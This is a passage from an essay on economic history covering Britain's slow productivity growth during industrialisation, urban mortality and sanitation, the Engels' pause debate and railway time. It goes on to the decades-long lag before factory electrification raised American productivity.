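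These gaps could hide a good deal of productivity growth, but probably not enough to restore the older, higher estimate. If the missing industries made up 20 per cent of the economy and their productivity grew 1 percentage point a year faster than Crafts assumed, the national rate would rise by 0.2 points, from 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. To reach Feinstein's 1.3 per cent, their productivity would have to grow 5 points a year faster than Crafts assumed.

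Later research supported part of the complaint. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts accepts that more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than he and others had assumed. Fewer workers must therefore have joined it later, so output per worker must have risen faster. His revised figures for industry are higher than those of the 1980s but lower than the older ones.

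Berg and Hudson also argued that an industrial revolution might not show up even in perfect national accounts. Paper making mechanised while its output grew slowly, and coal mining grew at a respectable rate with hand tools. Women's and children's work, regional specialisation and the organisation of production could all change radically without much effect on GDP. This is a sound argument against treating slow growth as proof that little happened. But using the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for explosive growth also requires evidence that growth was fast, which this argument doesn't provide.

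In 1997 the economic historian Peter Temin used trade data to test the view that Britain's growth was gradual. Countries tend to export what they make relatively cheaply, so if only cotton, iron and a few other industries had become more productive, Britain should have exported those goods and imported other manufactures. Yet it kept exporting many other manufactured goods. Temin concluded that productivity had risen across much of industry.

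Crafts and Knick Harley, who had worked with him on the revised growth figures, replied in 2000 with a simulation of British trade. A growing population on a fixed amount of land needed imported food, and Britain had to pay for it with exports. In the simulation, Britain exported the other manufactures even without much technical progress in making them. The trade data are therefore compatible with progress in only a few industries as well as with the broader progress Temin argued for, so they can't establish which occurred.

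Another objection is that Crafts's account of steam leaves out spillovers, the gains that a technology brings to firms that neither make it nor pay for it. If cheap, steady power lets a factory owner rearrange the whole building, for example, the extra output does not appear as a fall in the cost of a horsepower.

There is little evidence of large spillovers from steam before 1850. Von Tunzelmann pointed out that inventors had developed all the famous textile machines for other sources of power. The economic historian Gary Hawke found that early railways hardly changed where firms located, since Birmingham and Manchester had already grown up around canals. Spillovers were probably larger later in the century. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, delivered power more smoothly and helped manufacturers concentrate production in larger works, and steamships made trade cheaper. Crafts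 therefore expects that including spillovers would raise the estimate of steam's late contribution but leave the early one small. That is reasonable for factories and railways, but it does not account for the coal that engines had made accessible before 1760.

### Mechanics and their skills

Watt's difficulties in building his engine help explain why invention alone did so little at first. He built an experimental engine in Scotland in 1768, but its cylinder was flimsy and fitted badly. He made progress after he moved to Boulton's metal works in Birmingham in 1774 and the ironmaster John Wilkinson began to supply accurately made cylinders. Even there, workers had to make everything by hand, and Watt wrote that the main hindrance to erecting engines was "always smith-work".

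In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023), Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda asked why some English counties industrialised between the 1760s and the 1830s and others did not. They found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high, and that literacy, banks and closeness to coal explained little.

In the 2020 version of their paper, Kelly and colleagues tested this for textiles by comparing the share of men who worked in the industry in 41 counties in 1831. To measure older skills, they counted the mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 or over in the 1851 census by county of birth, since most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the 1790s. Skills, wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained 70 per cent of the differences in textile employment between counties. A county with 1 per cent more of these craftsmen had about 2 per cent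 more textile employment, and one with 1 per cent higher wages had about 6 per cent less.

Mills might have attracted mechanics instead of the other way round. The researchers therefore predicted later skills from the price of a watchmaking apprenticeship in the mid-eighteenth century, before most of the mills existed. They expected this price to be low where metalworkers were plentiful. Using these predictions left the results unchanged. Skills and low wages also explained little about where trades with static technology, such as shoemaking and food processing, were located.

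This is good evidence about where mills were built, though 41 counties are too few to rule out every other difference between north and south as the cause. It is weaker evidence about why Britain as a whole industrialised. Coal also mattered more than its weak link with textiles suggests. Kelly and colleagues argue that it gave metalworkers cheap heat for centuries before it drove many machines, and that Britain's skilled craftsmen came out of those trades. If so, the famous inventions look less sudden, because they relied on skills that no inventor could have created in a few years.

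### A break without a date

Some contemporaries noticed the change early. In 1806 Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate and writer on statistics, wrote that nobody could view 30 years of progress in manufactures "without wonder and astonishment" (quoted in Berg and Hudson). He mentioned the steam engine but gave more credit to textile machinery. In 1820 the factory owner Robert Owen said that productive power had increased enormously, but that nobody had the data to measure the increase.

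National figures for the same years show little acceleration. In Crafts's 2019 estimates, total factor productivity grew by 0.15 per cent a year in 1700–60 and by 0.19 per cent in 1800–30, a difference far too small to detect with records this poor. The changes Colquhoun and Owen saw in cotton mills had little effect on the national figures because cotton was a small part of the economy.

| | Growth of output, % a year | Time for output to double | Growth of output per hour worked, % a year |
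|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 103 years | 0.25 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | 82 years | −0.01 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 47 years | 0.46 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 43 years | 0.29 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 29 years | 1.11 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 29 years | 2.06 |
| 1873–1913 | 1.86 | 37 years | 1.06 |

The growth rate of output more than tripled over about a century, and no single year marks the change. A historian might put the break around 1780 based on total output, but after 1830 based on output per hour. For most of that century, doubling times shortened, as they would in hyperbolic growth, but they stopped shortening in the 1850s and lengthened after 1873.

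Steam's rise and fall do not explain this pattern. Growth in output per hour fell by one percentage point after 1873, while steam's contribution fell by only 0.17 points. Even in the slower years up to 1913, output per hour grew about four times as fast as in 1700–60, before industrialisation.

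## Growing towns, stagnant wages and faster travel, 1800–1870

In 1801 about 30 per cent of the English lived in towns of 2,500 people or more. In England and Wales, the urban share of the population had passed half by the 1851 census and reached about 80 per cent by the 1890s. No earlier society had become mostly urban. Yet output per worker rose by only about 10 per cent between 1800 and 1830. People who lived through these decades saw towns grow, trades disappear and travel become much faster, but little of this appears in national growth figures.

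### Migration to the towns

Manchester grew from around 8,500 people in 1700 to 311,000 in 1851, according to *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870* (Davenport, 2021). Liverpool grew from about 5,000 people in 1700 to 83,000 in 1801 and 376,000 in 1851.

Liverpool's growth rate hardly changed between the eighteenth century, when its population doubled about every 25 years, and the first half of the nineteenth, when it doubled about every 23. But the town gained 78,000 people in the first hundred years and 293,000 in the next fifty. Builders, water companies and gravediggers had to cope with the number of people rather than the growth rate, so steady exponential growth was enough to overwhelm them.

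Most newcomers were teenagers or single young adults. By 1851 migrants were the majority of adults in every fast-growing industrial town.

### Death rates in industrial towns

William Farr, the statistician at the General Register Office, estimated that life expectancy at birth in 1841 was 45 years in largely rural Surrey and 26 in Liverpool. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) compared the central districts of seven large towns over a longer period.

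| Life expectancy at birth, years | 1838–44 | 1851–60 | 1861–70 | 1871–80 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | 27 | 27 | 25 | 28 | 30 |
| Manchester | 28 | 30 | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| Bristol | 33 | 35 | 36 | 37 | 43 |
| Birmingham | 36 | 35 | 35 | 37 | 38 |
| Average of seven towns | 33 | 33 | 33 | 35 | 39 |

The averages are this low mainly because so many children died. On Davenport's figures for 1838–44, about 47 per cent of children born in central Liverpool died before age five, compared with about 17 per cent in mostly rural districts of north Devon. Liverpool was an extreme case, partly because many destitute Irish migrants landed there.

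Cities had been even deadlier a century earlier. London's Quakers, who were fairly well off, had a life expectancy of about 21 years in 1700–49. Smallpox alone caused a fifth of burials in Manchester in the mid-eighteenth century, and vaccination didn't spread until after 1800. By the nineteenth century even Liverpool and Manchester had more births than deaths, whereas earlier cities had often needed migrants to maintain their populations.

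Historians disagree about whether towns became deadlier again between 1820 and 1850. *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (Szreter and Mooney, 1998) estimated that life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people was only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. Szreter blamed local politics, arguing that new industrial towns lacked experienced governments and that the small property owners who dominated them didn't want to pay for drains or decent housing.

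Davenport objected that the estimate for the 1830s came from Glasgow alone, and the one for the 1840s from official life tables for Liverpool and Manchester. The Liverpool table covered a single year, and the Manchester table left out the more rural parts of the district, which later figures included. Using seven years of deaths and constant boundaries raises the estimate of life expectancy from 26 to 27 in Liverpool and from 25 to 28 in Manchester. The average for the seven towns then stays at 33 from 1838 to 1870.

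This leaves little sign of a special crisis in the 1840s, but it can't rule out a fall before 1838, because the large English towns have no comparable earlier records. Davenport therefore looked at eight villages and market towns that do. Deaths between the first and fifth birthdays rose from an average of 76 per 1,000 children in 1825–37 to 96 in 1838–44, although the later figures cover larger districts around the same places. Child mortality also rose in rural Sweden and in Stockholm, which was hardly growing. Davenport suggested that scarlet fever bacteria had become more dangerous, which would have affected both town and country.

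Szreter and Mooney rejected this in *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends* (2020). They argued that scarlet fever had no significant recorded effect until the 1840s and killed the most children after 1850, too late to explain the earlier rise. In *Nineteenth-century mortality trends*, Davenport replied with new evidence that scarlet fever was already a major cause of death by the late 1830s.

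Even so, scarlet fever probably explains only part of the increase. It caused about 7 per cent of deaths at ages one to four in Manchester in 1830–44. If the share was similar in the eight smaller places, the disease accounted for about 7 of the 96 deaths per 1,000, or roughly a third of the rise. The case for a sharp decline confined to industrial towns is also weak. The best-supported finding is that life expectancy in the big towns was very low and did not improve for at least 30 years after 1838.

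Adult heights might help settle the matter, since childhood hunger and disease stunt growth. Men in army and prison records became shorter around the middle of the century, which suggests that health was getting worse. But soldiers were volunteers, so if better civilian jobs attracted the taller and healthier men, the average recruit would have become shorter even if the average man had not. Davenport notes that historians still dispute how reliable these samples are.

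### What sanitation changed

Edwin Chadwick and other reformers campaigned for drains and clean water in the 1840s, and several northern towns took over their water supply around 1850. Manchester piped clean water from the Pennines. Large and sustained spending came later, after Acts of 1866, 1872 and 1875 required towns to supply clean water and remove sewage, and offered them cheap loans. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2022), in *New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline*, trace what happened to each disease:

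- Cholera virtually disappeared after the epidemic of 1866.
- Dysentery was rare by the 1870s.
- Typhoid declined in the 1870s and early 1880s, then changed little until about 1900.
- Diarrhoea among infants did not decline until after 1900.

The differences make sense if the diseases spread differently. Cholera and typhoid spread mainly through drinking water. The infections that gave babies diarrhoea also spread by hands, flies and food, so clean water did not help much while waste remained in pits and pails near the house. Many homes still had no flush toilet in 1911.

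Estimates of the total benefit vary widely. Jonathan Chapman attributed up to 60 per cent of the fall in urban mortality between 1861 and 1900 to public investment, which he measured by towns' debts, though these also paid for things like trams and gasworks. Bernard Harris and Andrew Hinde found no clear link between loans for sanitation and falling death rates, and noted that mortality fell in the countryside too. Aidt and colleagues measured spending on sewers and water separately in the largest towns outside London. They found that sewers by themselves accounted for about 13 per cent of the decline in mortality between 1880 and 1909, and that sewers saved more lives where towns had also invested in water.

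The decline in scarlet fever makes it harder to credit sanitation with the whole improvement after 1870. The disease caused 13 per cent of deaths at ages one to four in the 1870s but less than 4 per cent in the 1880s, and sewers would not have stopped it. Cholera is poor evidence that industrial towns were unusually filthy. *Cholera as a 'sanitary test' of British cities, 1831–1866* found that northern textile towns were at notably low risk, probably because they had fast streams and plentiful springs.

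### The Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels, the son of a German textile manufacturer, described the poverty he had seen in Manchester in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). In 2009 the economic historian Robert Allen gave the name "Engels' pause" to the decades when real wages lagged behind output per worker. In his most often quoted figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent.

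Allen attributed the gap to a shortage of capital. New machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose. Capitalists reinvested much of their profits in more machines. By the middle of the century, there was enough capital to equip workers with the new technology, and wages then rose along with output. He estimated that labour's share of national income fell from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 44.4 per cent in 1860.

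In his 2020 study of wages, Crafts challenged both the figures and the explanation. Allen's method should have given a 39 per cent rise in output per worker, and Allen's own price index gave an 18 per cent rise in real wages. Newer data give rises of 38 and 21 per cent, still a considerable gap. Other researchers have estimated that real wages rose by 35 or even 46 per cent over the same period, which would nearly eliminate the pause, but Crafts saw no good reason to prefer their wage data.

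His main objection concerns prices. Labour's share depends on wages relative to the price of what workers produce:

labour's share = (money wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

Allen had to use the cost of living instead, because there was no suitable series for the price of output. The cost of living and the price of output diverged because Britain's manufactured exports, especially cotton cloth, became much cheaper, while workers spent most of their money on food and rent.

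The choice of price index used to adjust wages affects the estimate of labour's share of income. Between 1800 and 1840, output per worker rose by 26 per cent. Wages rose by 34 per cent relative to the price of output, so labour's share increased from 55.8 to 59.2 per cent. Wages rose by only 16 per cent relative to the cost of living, and using that figure to calculate labour's share would make it appear to fall to about 51 per cent.

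| | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Real earnings at the cost of living (1770 = 100) | Labour's share, Crafts | Labour's share, Allen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 61.0% | 56.5% |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 59.0% | 48.3% |
| 1830 | 124.7 | 114.3 | 60.7% | 49.9% |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 59.2% | 49.0% |
| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | 65.3% | 47.4% |
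| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 60.2% | 44.4% |

In Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17.2 per cent of income in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860, almost entirely at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent. In his view, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. Allen's later work supports him on labour's share, which Allen estimated from tables of incomes by social class at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846.

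Bouscasse and colleagues also reject the idea that profits took the gains, and put more weight on population growth. England had about 5.7 million people in 1740 and 11.5 million in 1821. Based on their estimate from the Black Death, that doubling alone would have cut wages by almost 40 per cent if land had stayed as important to production as before. Population growth can explain why wages stagnated, but not directly why they lagged behind output per worker, because in their simplest model adding workers to the same land reduces both by the same percentage. Population growth may have contributed to the gap indirectly, by making food more expensive relative to manufactures.

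Crafts better explains who received the income, but workers still gained little. In 1830 average earnings bought only 14 per cent more than in 1770. The average also hides heavy losses among handloom weavers. Mechanical spinning made yarn plentiful, which at first benefited the people who wove it at home. The number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and their pay peaked at 276 pence a week in 1805. Then power looms spread, and the trade collapsed within one working life. By 1830 weekly pay was back to 75 pence, the same as in 1770, and by 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers remained.

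### Railway speed and railway time

Travel had been getting faster long before the railways. In 1754 a coach company advertised a ten-day summer journey from London to Edinburgh. By the 1830s better roads, lighter coaches and frequent changes of horses had cut the journey to about 43 hours. But coaches were still pulled by horses, which limited their speed, and even the fastest averaged only about 10 miles an hour.

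| Journey from London | Early coach | Coach in the 1830s | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | 10 days (1754) | about 43 hours | 10½ hours (1862) |
| Bristol | 16 hours (1784) | about 12 hours | about 4 hours (1841) |

Whether this counts as a discontinuity depends on the route. Coaches to Bristol had become about a third faster in 50 years, and then trains tripled the speed of the journey. At the old rate of improvement, a tripling would have taken about 190 years. On the Edinburgh route, where coaches had improved much more, the gain from rail equalled only about 65 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the change took a generation to complete. Speeds then levelled off. The fastest regular trains to Edinburgh still took more than eight hours in 1900.

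Fares kept many people off the trains at first. An Act of 1844 required railway companies to run at least one train a day at a penny a mile. Even at that price, the trip from London to Bristol cost nearly ten shillings, about a week's pay for a farm labourer. Passengers in Britain made roughly 70 million railway journeys in 1850 and more than 300 million in 1870. Railways made their largest contribution to economic growth after 1850, so the speed record jumped well before most people travelled often or railways had much effect on the economy.

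Trains also changed how people told the time. Towns set their clocks by the sun, which reaches its highest point about ten minutes later in Bristol than in London. A coach guard could adjust his watch along the way, but a railway timetable with a different time for every station was confusing. Trains sharing a track could also collide if their crews' watches showed different times. The Great Western Railway adopted London time in 1840, and most other British companies did so around 1848. From 1852 the Royal Observatory at Greenwich sent time signals by electric telegraph.

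By 1855 nearly all public clocks in Britain showed Greenwich time, but Parliament did not make it the legal standard for Great Britain until 1880. In 1858 a judge in Dorchester opened his court at ten by Greenwich time and decided a case against a man who had not yet arrived. A higher court ordered a new trial because the judge had ruled before ten by local time.

### Carlyle, Heine, Marx and Engels

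The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle called his time "the Mechanical Age" in *Signs of the Times* (1829), a year before the railway between Liverpool and Manchester opened. He argued that machinery was changing how people thought as well as how they worked. The ruin of the handloom weavers fits his description much better than the slow growth of national productivity. Carlyle also believed that the gap between rich and poor was widening, which Allen's estimates of labour's share of income support but Crafts's do not.

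The German poet Heinrich Heine was living in Paris when railways to Rouen and Orléans opened in May 1843. "Space is killed by the railways, and we are left with time alone," he wrote. The change was real, but he exaggerated it, since each journey still took about four and a half hours. More unusually, he said that thoughtful people felt dread because nobody could foresee the consequences. This is an early expression of the prediction horizon. Although the trains' speed was easy to measure, Heine could not work out from it how people would live once they were used to travelling so fast.

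Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* (1848) that "all that is solid melts into air", and claimed that the capitalist class had created greater productive forces in barely a hundred years than all earlier generations together. The second claim was certainly true of British steam and water power. But steady exponential growth is enough to make such a claim true, as with Price's remark about living scientists.

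Marx and Engels wrongly expected workers to become poorer as industry advanced, a reasonable conclusion from what Engels had seen in Manchester in the early 1840s. On the figures Crafts uses, real earnings rose by about 17 per cent between 1840 and 1850. By 1850 their growth since 1770 had almost caught up with that of output per worker, so the pause in wage growth was ending just as the *Manifesto* appeared.

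## Electric power in factories and homes, 1880–1930

Electric motors overtook steam in American factories in less than 40 years, while steam engines had taken more than a century to match water wheels as a source of power for British industry. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reports that a factory probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery in 1883, and that by 1919 motors made up more than half of all capacity for driving machines. Yet productivity in American manufacturing grew slowly until the end of the First World War, then very fast in the 1920s. Economic historians disagree about why the gains took so long and how much of the 1920s growth electricity caused.

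### Engines, shafts and belts

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel line shafts about 3 inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. Other belts ran through holes in the ceilings to drive the floors above. Owners stacked the floors around the engine so that no machine stood very far from it, according to History News Network.

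The shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. By estimates from the time, turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke down, work stopped in a whole room or the entire factory. Fire could also spread through the holes made for the belts.

### From one motor to hundreds

Early motors had less than one horsepower. In 1885 Frank Sprague, a former employee of Thomas Edison, introduced reliable larger ones, and many factory owners put a motor where the engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, two motors in the basement turned the old shafts, one driving 1,200 looms and the other 500. The mill now got cheap power from a distant dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

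With group drive, owners divided the machines into groups and gave each group a motor and a short line shaft. By 1892 General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, about 120 feet each. One department could now stop without stopping the rest. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of total production costs.

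Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Group drive had already allowed builders to put departments in separate wings, but within each department the machines still stood in line under a shaft. Now managers could arrange the machines in the order the work followed, so workers carried materials over shorter distances. With no belts overhead, cranes could travel anywhere and light reached the whole floor. With unit drive, the US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building.

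In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had installed electric drive. They often reported that output had risen by 20 or 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker probably heard more from satisfied owners than from disappointed ones, but even a third of that gain would have been worth far more than the fuel.

### Why unit drive took so long

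A manufacturer usually needed a new building to get the full benefit of electric power. A single-storey hall suited a continuous flow of materials better than several floors around an engine, and it could be lighter because its roof carried no shafts. But few owners wanted to scrap a steam plant that still worked. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes slow adoption before the 1920s mainly to this reluctance. High investment in the 1920s then produced many new factories.

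Unit drive also required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, whereas machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once. Toolmakers had to redesign their products too, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range.

Electricity was often expensive or unavailable. In 1909 factories still generated their own current for 64 per cent of their motor capacity. Over the next decade, power companies built larger stations with steam turbines and extended their networks. By 1919 factories bought the electricity for 57 per cent of their motor capacity.

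Managers had to learn to plan a factory around the movement of materials instead of around a shaft, and they couldn't learn this just by buying motors. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and provide free engineering help. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses.

Some engineers foresaw much of the change. At a meeting in 1895, one expected small electric cranes to revolutionise the handling of materials. In 1904 another was confident that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. This happened later than he expected, and unit drive became the most common method only in the late 1910s and the 1920s. Electrification is therefore a poor example of a prediction horizon, at least inside the factory.

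### The productivity jump of the 1920s

The economist John Kendrick compiled the standard figures for American productivity in this period. The table combines his indexes, as Devine reproduces them, with Devine's figures for motors.

| | Electric share of drive capacity | Electric motors, million horsepower | Output per hour worked (1899 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
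| 1899 | under 5% | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 4.6 | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 15.6 | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 33.7 | 220 | 107 |

Between 1919 and 1929, manufacturing output rose by 64 per cent with 5 per cent fewer hours of work and only 8 per cent more capital. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 5.3 per cent a year, up from 0.5 per cent in 1899–1919. The First World War does not explain the increase. David and Wright compared 1919–29 with the years before 1914 and found that annual growth in output per hour still jumped from 1.5 to 5.1 per cent.

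Motor capacity grew at a slower rate each decade, doubling about every three years in 1899–1909, every six in 1909–19 and every nine in the 1920s. If adding motors had been enough to raise productivity, the surge should have come earlier. Its timing fits better with a change in how manufacturers used motors, as they moved to unit drive and new layouts.

The improvement was also unusually broad. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, and the exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. David and Wright take this as evidence of a cause common to all industries.

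Changes in the labour market are another possible cause of the acceleration. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States. The war stopped this migration, and new laws then kept most would-be migrants out. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep experienced workers. David and Wright think that these changes and electrification reinforced each other, since a fast, continuous production line depends on reliable workers.

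Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer disputed the comparison with yeast in 2019. They also found broad productivity growth in 1899–1941, but attributed it to many different innovations rather than to one dominant technology such as electricity. Damron (2025) reports in *Gains from factory electrification* that growth-accounting studies by Bakker and colleagues and by the economic historian Paul David credit electricity with between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing TFP in 1919–29, which leaves at least half to other causes. The breadth of the growth does not show that electricity caused it, because expensive labour also affected every industry.

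TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent a year in 1873–1913 to 1.9 per cent in 1924–37. By the late 1930s British manufacturers used electricity about as widely as American ones, but their productivity had never grown nearly as fast as it did in America in the 1920s. David and Wright point to differences in management, schooling and the labour market to explain the gap.

The American surge did not last either. TFP growth in manufacturing fell to about 2 per cent a year in 1929–37, still well above the rate before 1919. Under hyperbolic growth, productivity growth would have kept accelerating.

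### The 40-year lag

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David (1990) replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* with the history of electric power. In a longer version of the paper, David (1989) suggested that people in 1900 might have said they saw dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". An observer in 1900 would have had as much reason for disappointment as one in 1990, since electricity then drove only about 5 per cent of factory machinery. It took roughly another two decades to reach half.

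Electricity is usually said to have taken about 40 years to raise productivity, which is a fair summary for American manufacturing as a whole. Edison's Pearl Street station in New York opened in September 1882 with 59 customers, according to Power Magazine. The surge in manufacturing productivity began 37 years later, and its midpoint came about 42 years after the station opened.

The American pattern fits less well elsewhere. In Britain, the lag was closer to 50 years. Public supply began there in 1881, but most of the national grid was completed only between 1929 and 1933, and manufacturing total factor productivity grew faster in 1929–37 than in 1924–29. The American lag falls to 34 years if it is counted from Sprague's motor instead of Pearl Street. Steam's lag was at least twice as long.

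Electric motors took about 17 of the 40 years to supply even 5 per cent of factory power. At that point, even the best reorganisation of factories could have done little for national productivity. Dynamos were not everywhere in 1900, contrary to David's joking remark about that year.

David and Wright did not think the lag was fixed. They thought the electrical precedent made it too early in the 1990s to be disappointed with computers, but said it couldn't show when, or whether, computers would bring a surge in productivity. The same caution applies to recent uses of the 40-year figure for artificial intelligence.

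### Faster gains near cheap power

National averages can hide places where a technology brought early gains. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) looked for such places in data on 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940. Electricity was cheapest near hydroelectric plants, because early power companies could not send it far cheaply. It should have mattered most to industries that already used a lot of power in 1890.

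The researchers therefore measured how the productivity gap between heavy and light users of power changed in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, and compared this with the change elsewhere. This method removes the effects of anything that helped an industry nationwide or all the industries in one county, leaving the extra gain to heavy users from being near cheap electricity.

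This gain appeared as early as 1900. By 1920, output per worker in a typical heavy user of electricity near a power plant had risen about 10 per cent relative to a typical light user, compared with the same two industries farther away. Within ten years of getting electricity, the heavy users also had more capital per worker, a wider range of occupations and fewer skilled craftsmen. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without regard to location, they again found the long delay.

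This is strong evidence that manufacturers could adapt quickly where electricity was cheap, so slow learning can't explain the whole delay. The study doesn't show how much electricity added to national productivity, because it measures only differences between industries and places. It also identifies access mainly from a 1912 map, so some counties that it treats as having cheap power in 1900 may have got it later. Other measures of access gave similar results, however.

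Damron studied individual cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Damron used records of 714 mills to compare the change in each mill's productivity when it electrified with the change at mills that did not. Electrification raised output per worker by 10 per cent and TFP by 9 per cent. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were considerably more productive than those that kept some steam or water power, which is consistent with David's argument about old equipment.

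Cost also mattered here. In the state's other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity. Factories owned by corporations were also more likely to have it, mainly because corporations had more capital. Mill workers shared the gains unevenly, with pay rising by about 4.5 per cent for the best-paid men and 3.5 per cent for the best-paid women, but not for the lowest-paid workers.

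A gain of 9 per cent is small next to the national surge. At 5.3 per cent a year, TFP in American manufacturing rose by about 68 per cent in the 1920s. If every factory in the country had electrified during that decade and gained as much as these mills, electrification would have raised TFP by only 9 per cent. Other industries may have gained more than cotton spinning, and new factories more than converted ones. Damron's records also don't distinguish group drive from unit drive, and a comparison between mills leaves out gains from knowledge that spread to all of them. Still, the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on the idea that electricity caused most of the surge.

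*Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, by Paul Gaggl and colleagues (2021), used geographic differences in access to electricity to study its effect on employment. According to Damron's summary, it found that electrification moved workers out of agriculture. Only about 10 per cent of American farms had electricity in 1930, so new jobs elsewhere probably mattered more than electric machines on the farm.

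### Steam, electricity and computers compared

Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, applied the same growth accounting to all three technologies and included spillovers where he could estimate them. His figures for steam differ slightly from those he published later.

| | Contribution to growth, percentage points a year | Share of growth in output per person |
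|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 4% |
| Steam, Britain, 1800–1830 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Steam, Britain, 1830–1860 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity, US, 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity, US, 1919–1929 only | 0.98 | 47% |
| Computers and communications, US, 1974–1990 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Computers and communications, US, 1991–1995 | 0.79 | 55% |
| Computers and communications, US, 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

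On these figures, computers were contributing more to growth when Solow made his joke than steam had at its peak before 1860. Crafts concluded that economists had expected too much too soon. Like early steam engines, computers at first made up too small a part of the country's capital to add much to growth.

Spillovers account for most of Crafts's estimate of electricity's contribution to growth in the 1920s. David and Wright had earlier related each industry's productivity growth to its use of unit drive, and their results implied that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing. Manufacturing made up about 30 per cent of the economy, so Crafts credited electricity with 0.7 points of national growth from spillovers. Without them, its contribution would have been only about 0.3 points. The estimate assumes that unit drive caused the productivity growth, which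 Damron's much smaller gains give some reason to question.

Statistical methods favour computers because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but nobody has done the same for motors or steam engines. A computer that is twice as fast at the same price counts as a large price cut. Crafts estimated that the adjustment adds nearly 0.2 percentage points a year to the contribution of computers. Without it, their contribution in 1974–90 was about 0.5 points a year, similar to that of electricity in 1899–1929 but well above that of steam.

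Growth in output per person hardly accelerated, even though the contributions rise from one technology to the next. Dividing the first column by the second gives growth of about 2.0 per cent a year for the United States in 1899–1929, 2.1 per cent in 1919–29 and 2.3 per cent in 1974–90. New technologies supplied a larger share of growth, but neither they nor the great surge in manufacturing made the whole economy grow much faster.

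### Electricity in the home

About 3 per cent of American homes had electric light by the turn of the century, according to a figure from David quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. In official statistics, the share of homes with electricity was 8 per cent in 1907, 24 per cent in 1917, 35 per cent in 1920, 53 per cent in 1925 and 68 per cent in 1930. Households passed the halfway mark a few years after factories did, and a little over 40 years after Pearl Street opened. Most of the homes without electricity in 1930 were in the countryside.

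National output includes the electricity and appliances that households buy, but not unpaid housework, so productivity figures miss much of what changed at home. These changes did not always save time. The sociologist Joann Vanek found in 1974 that American women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, partly because standards of cleanliness had risen.

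### Smil's case for 1867–1914

Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and technology, argues in *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005) that the inventions of 1867–1914 were the greatest technical discontinuity in history. He includes electric power, internal combustion engines, cheap steel, the synthesis of ammonia for fertiliser, and radio. In his view, these inventions were the technical foundations of the twentieth century, and later engineers mostly improved and spread them.

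The history of electric power supports him on this point. Nikola Tesla invented the alternating-current induction motor in 1888, and by about 1917 steam turbines had become the main machines for generating electricity. Both are still widely used, though engineers have greatly improved them.

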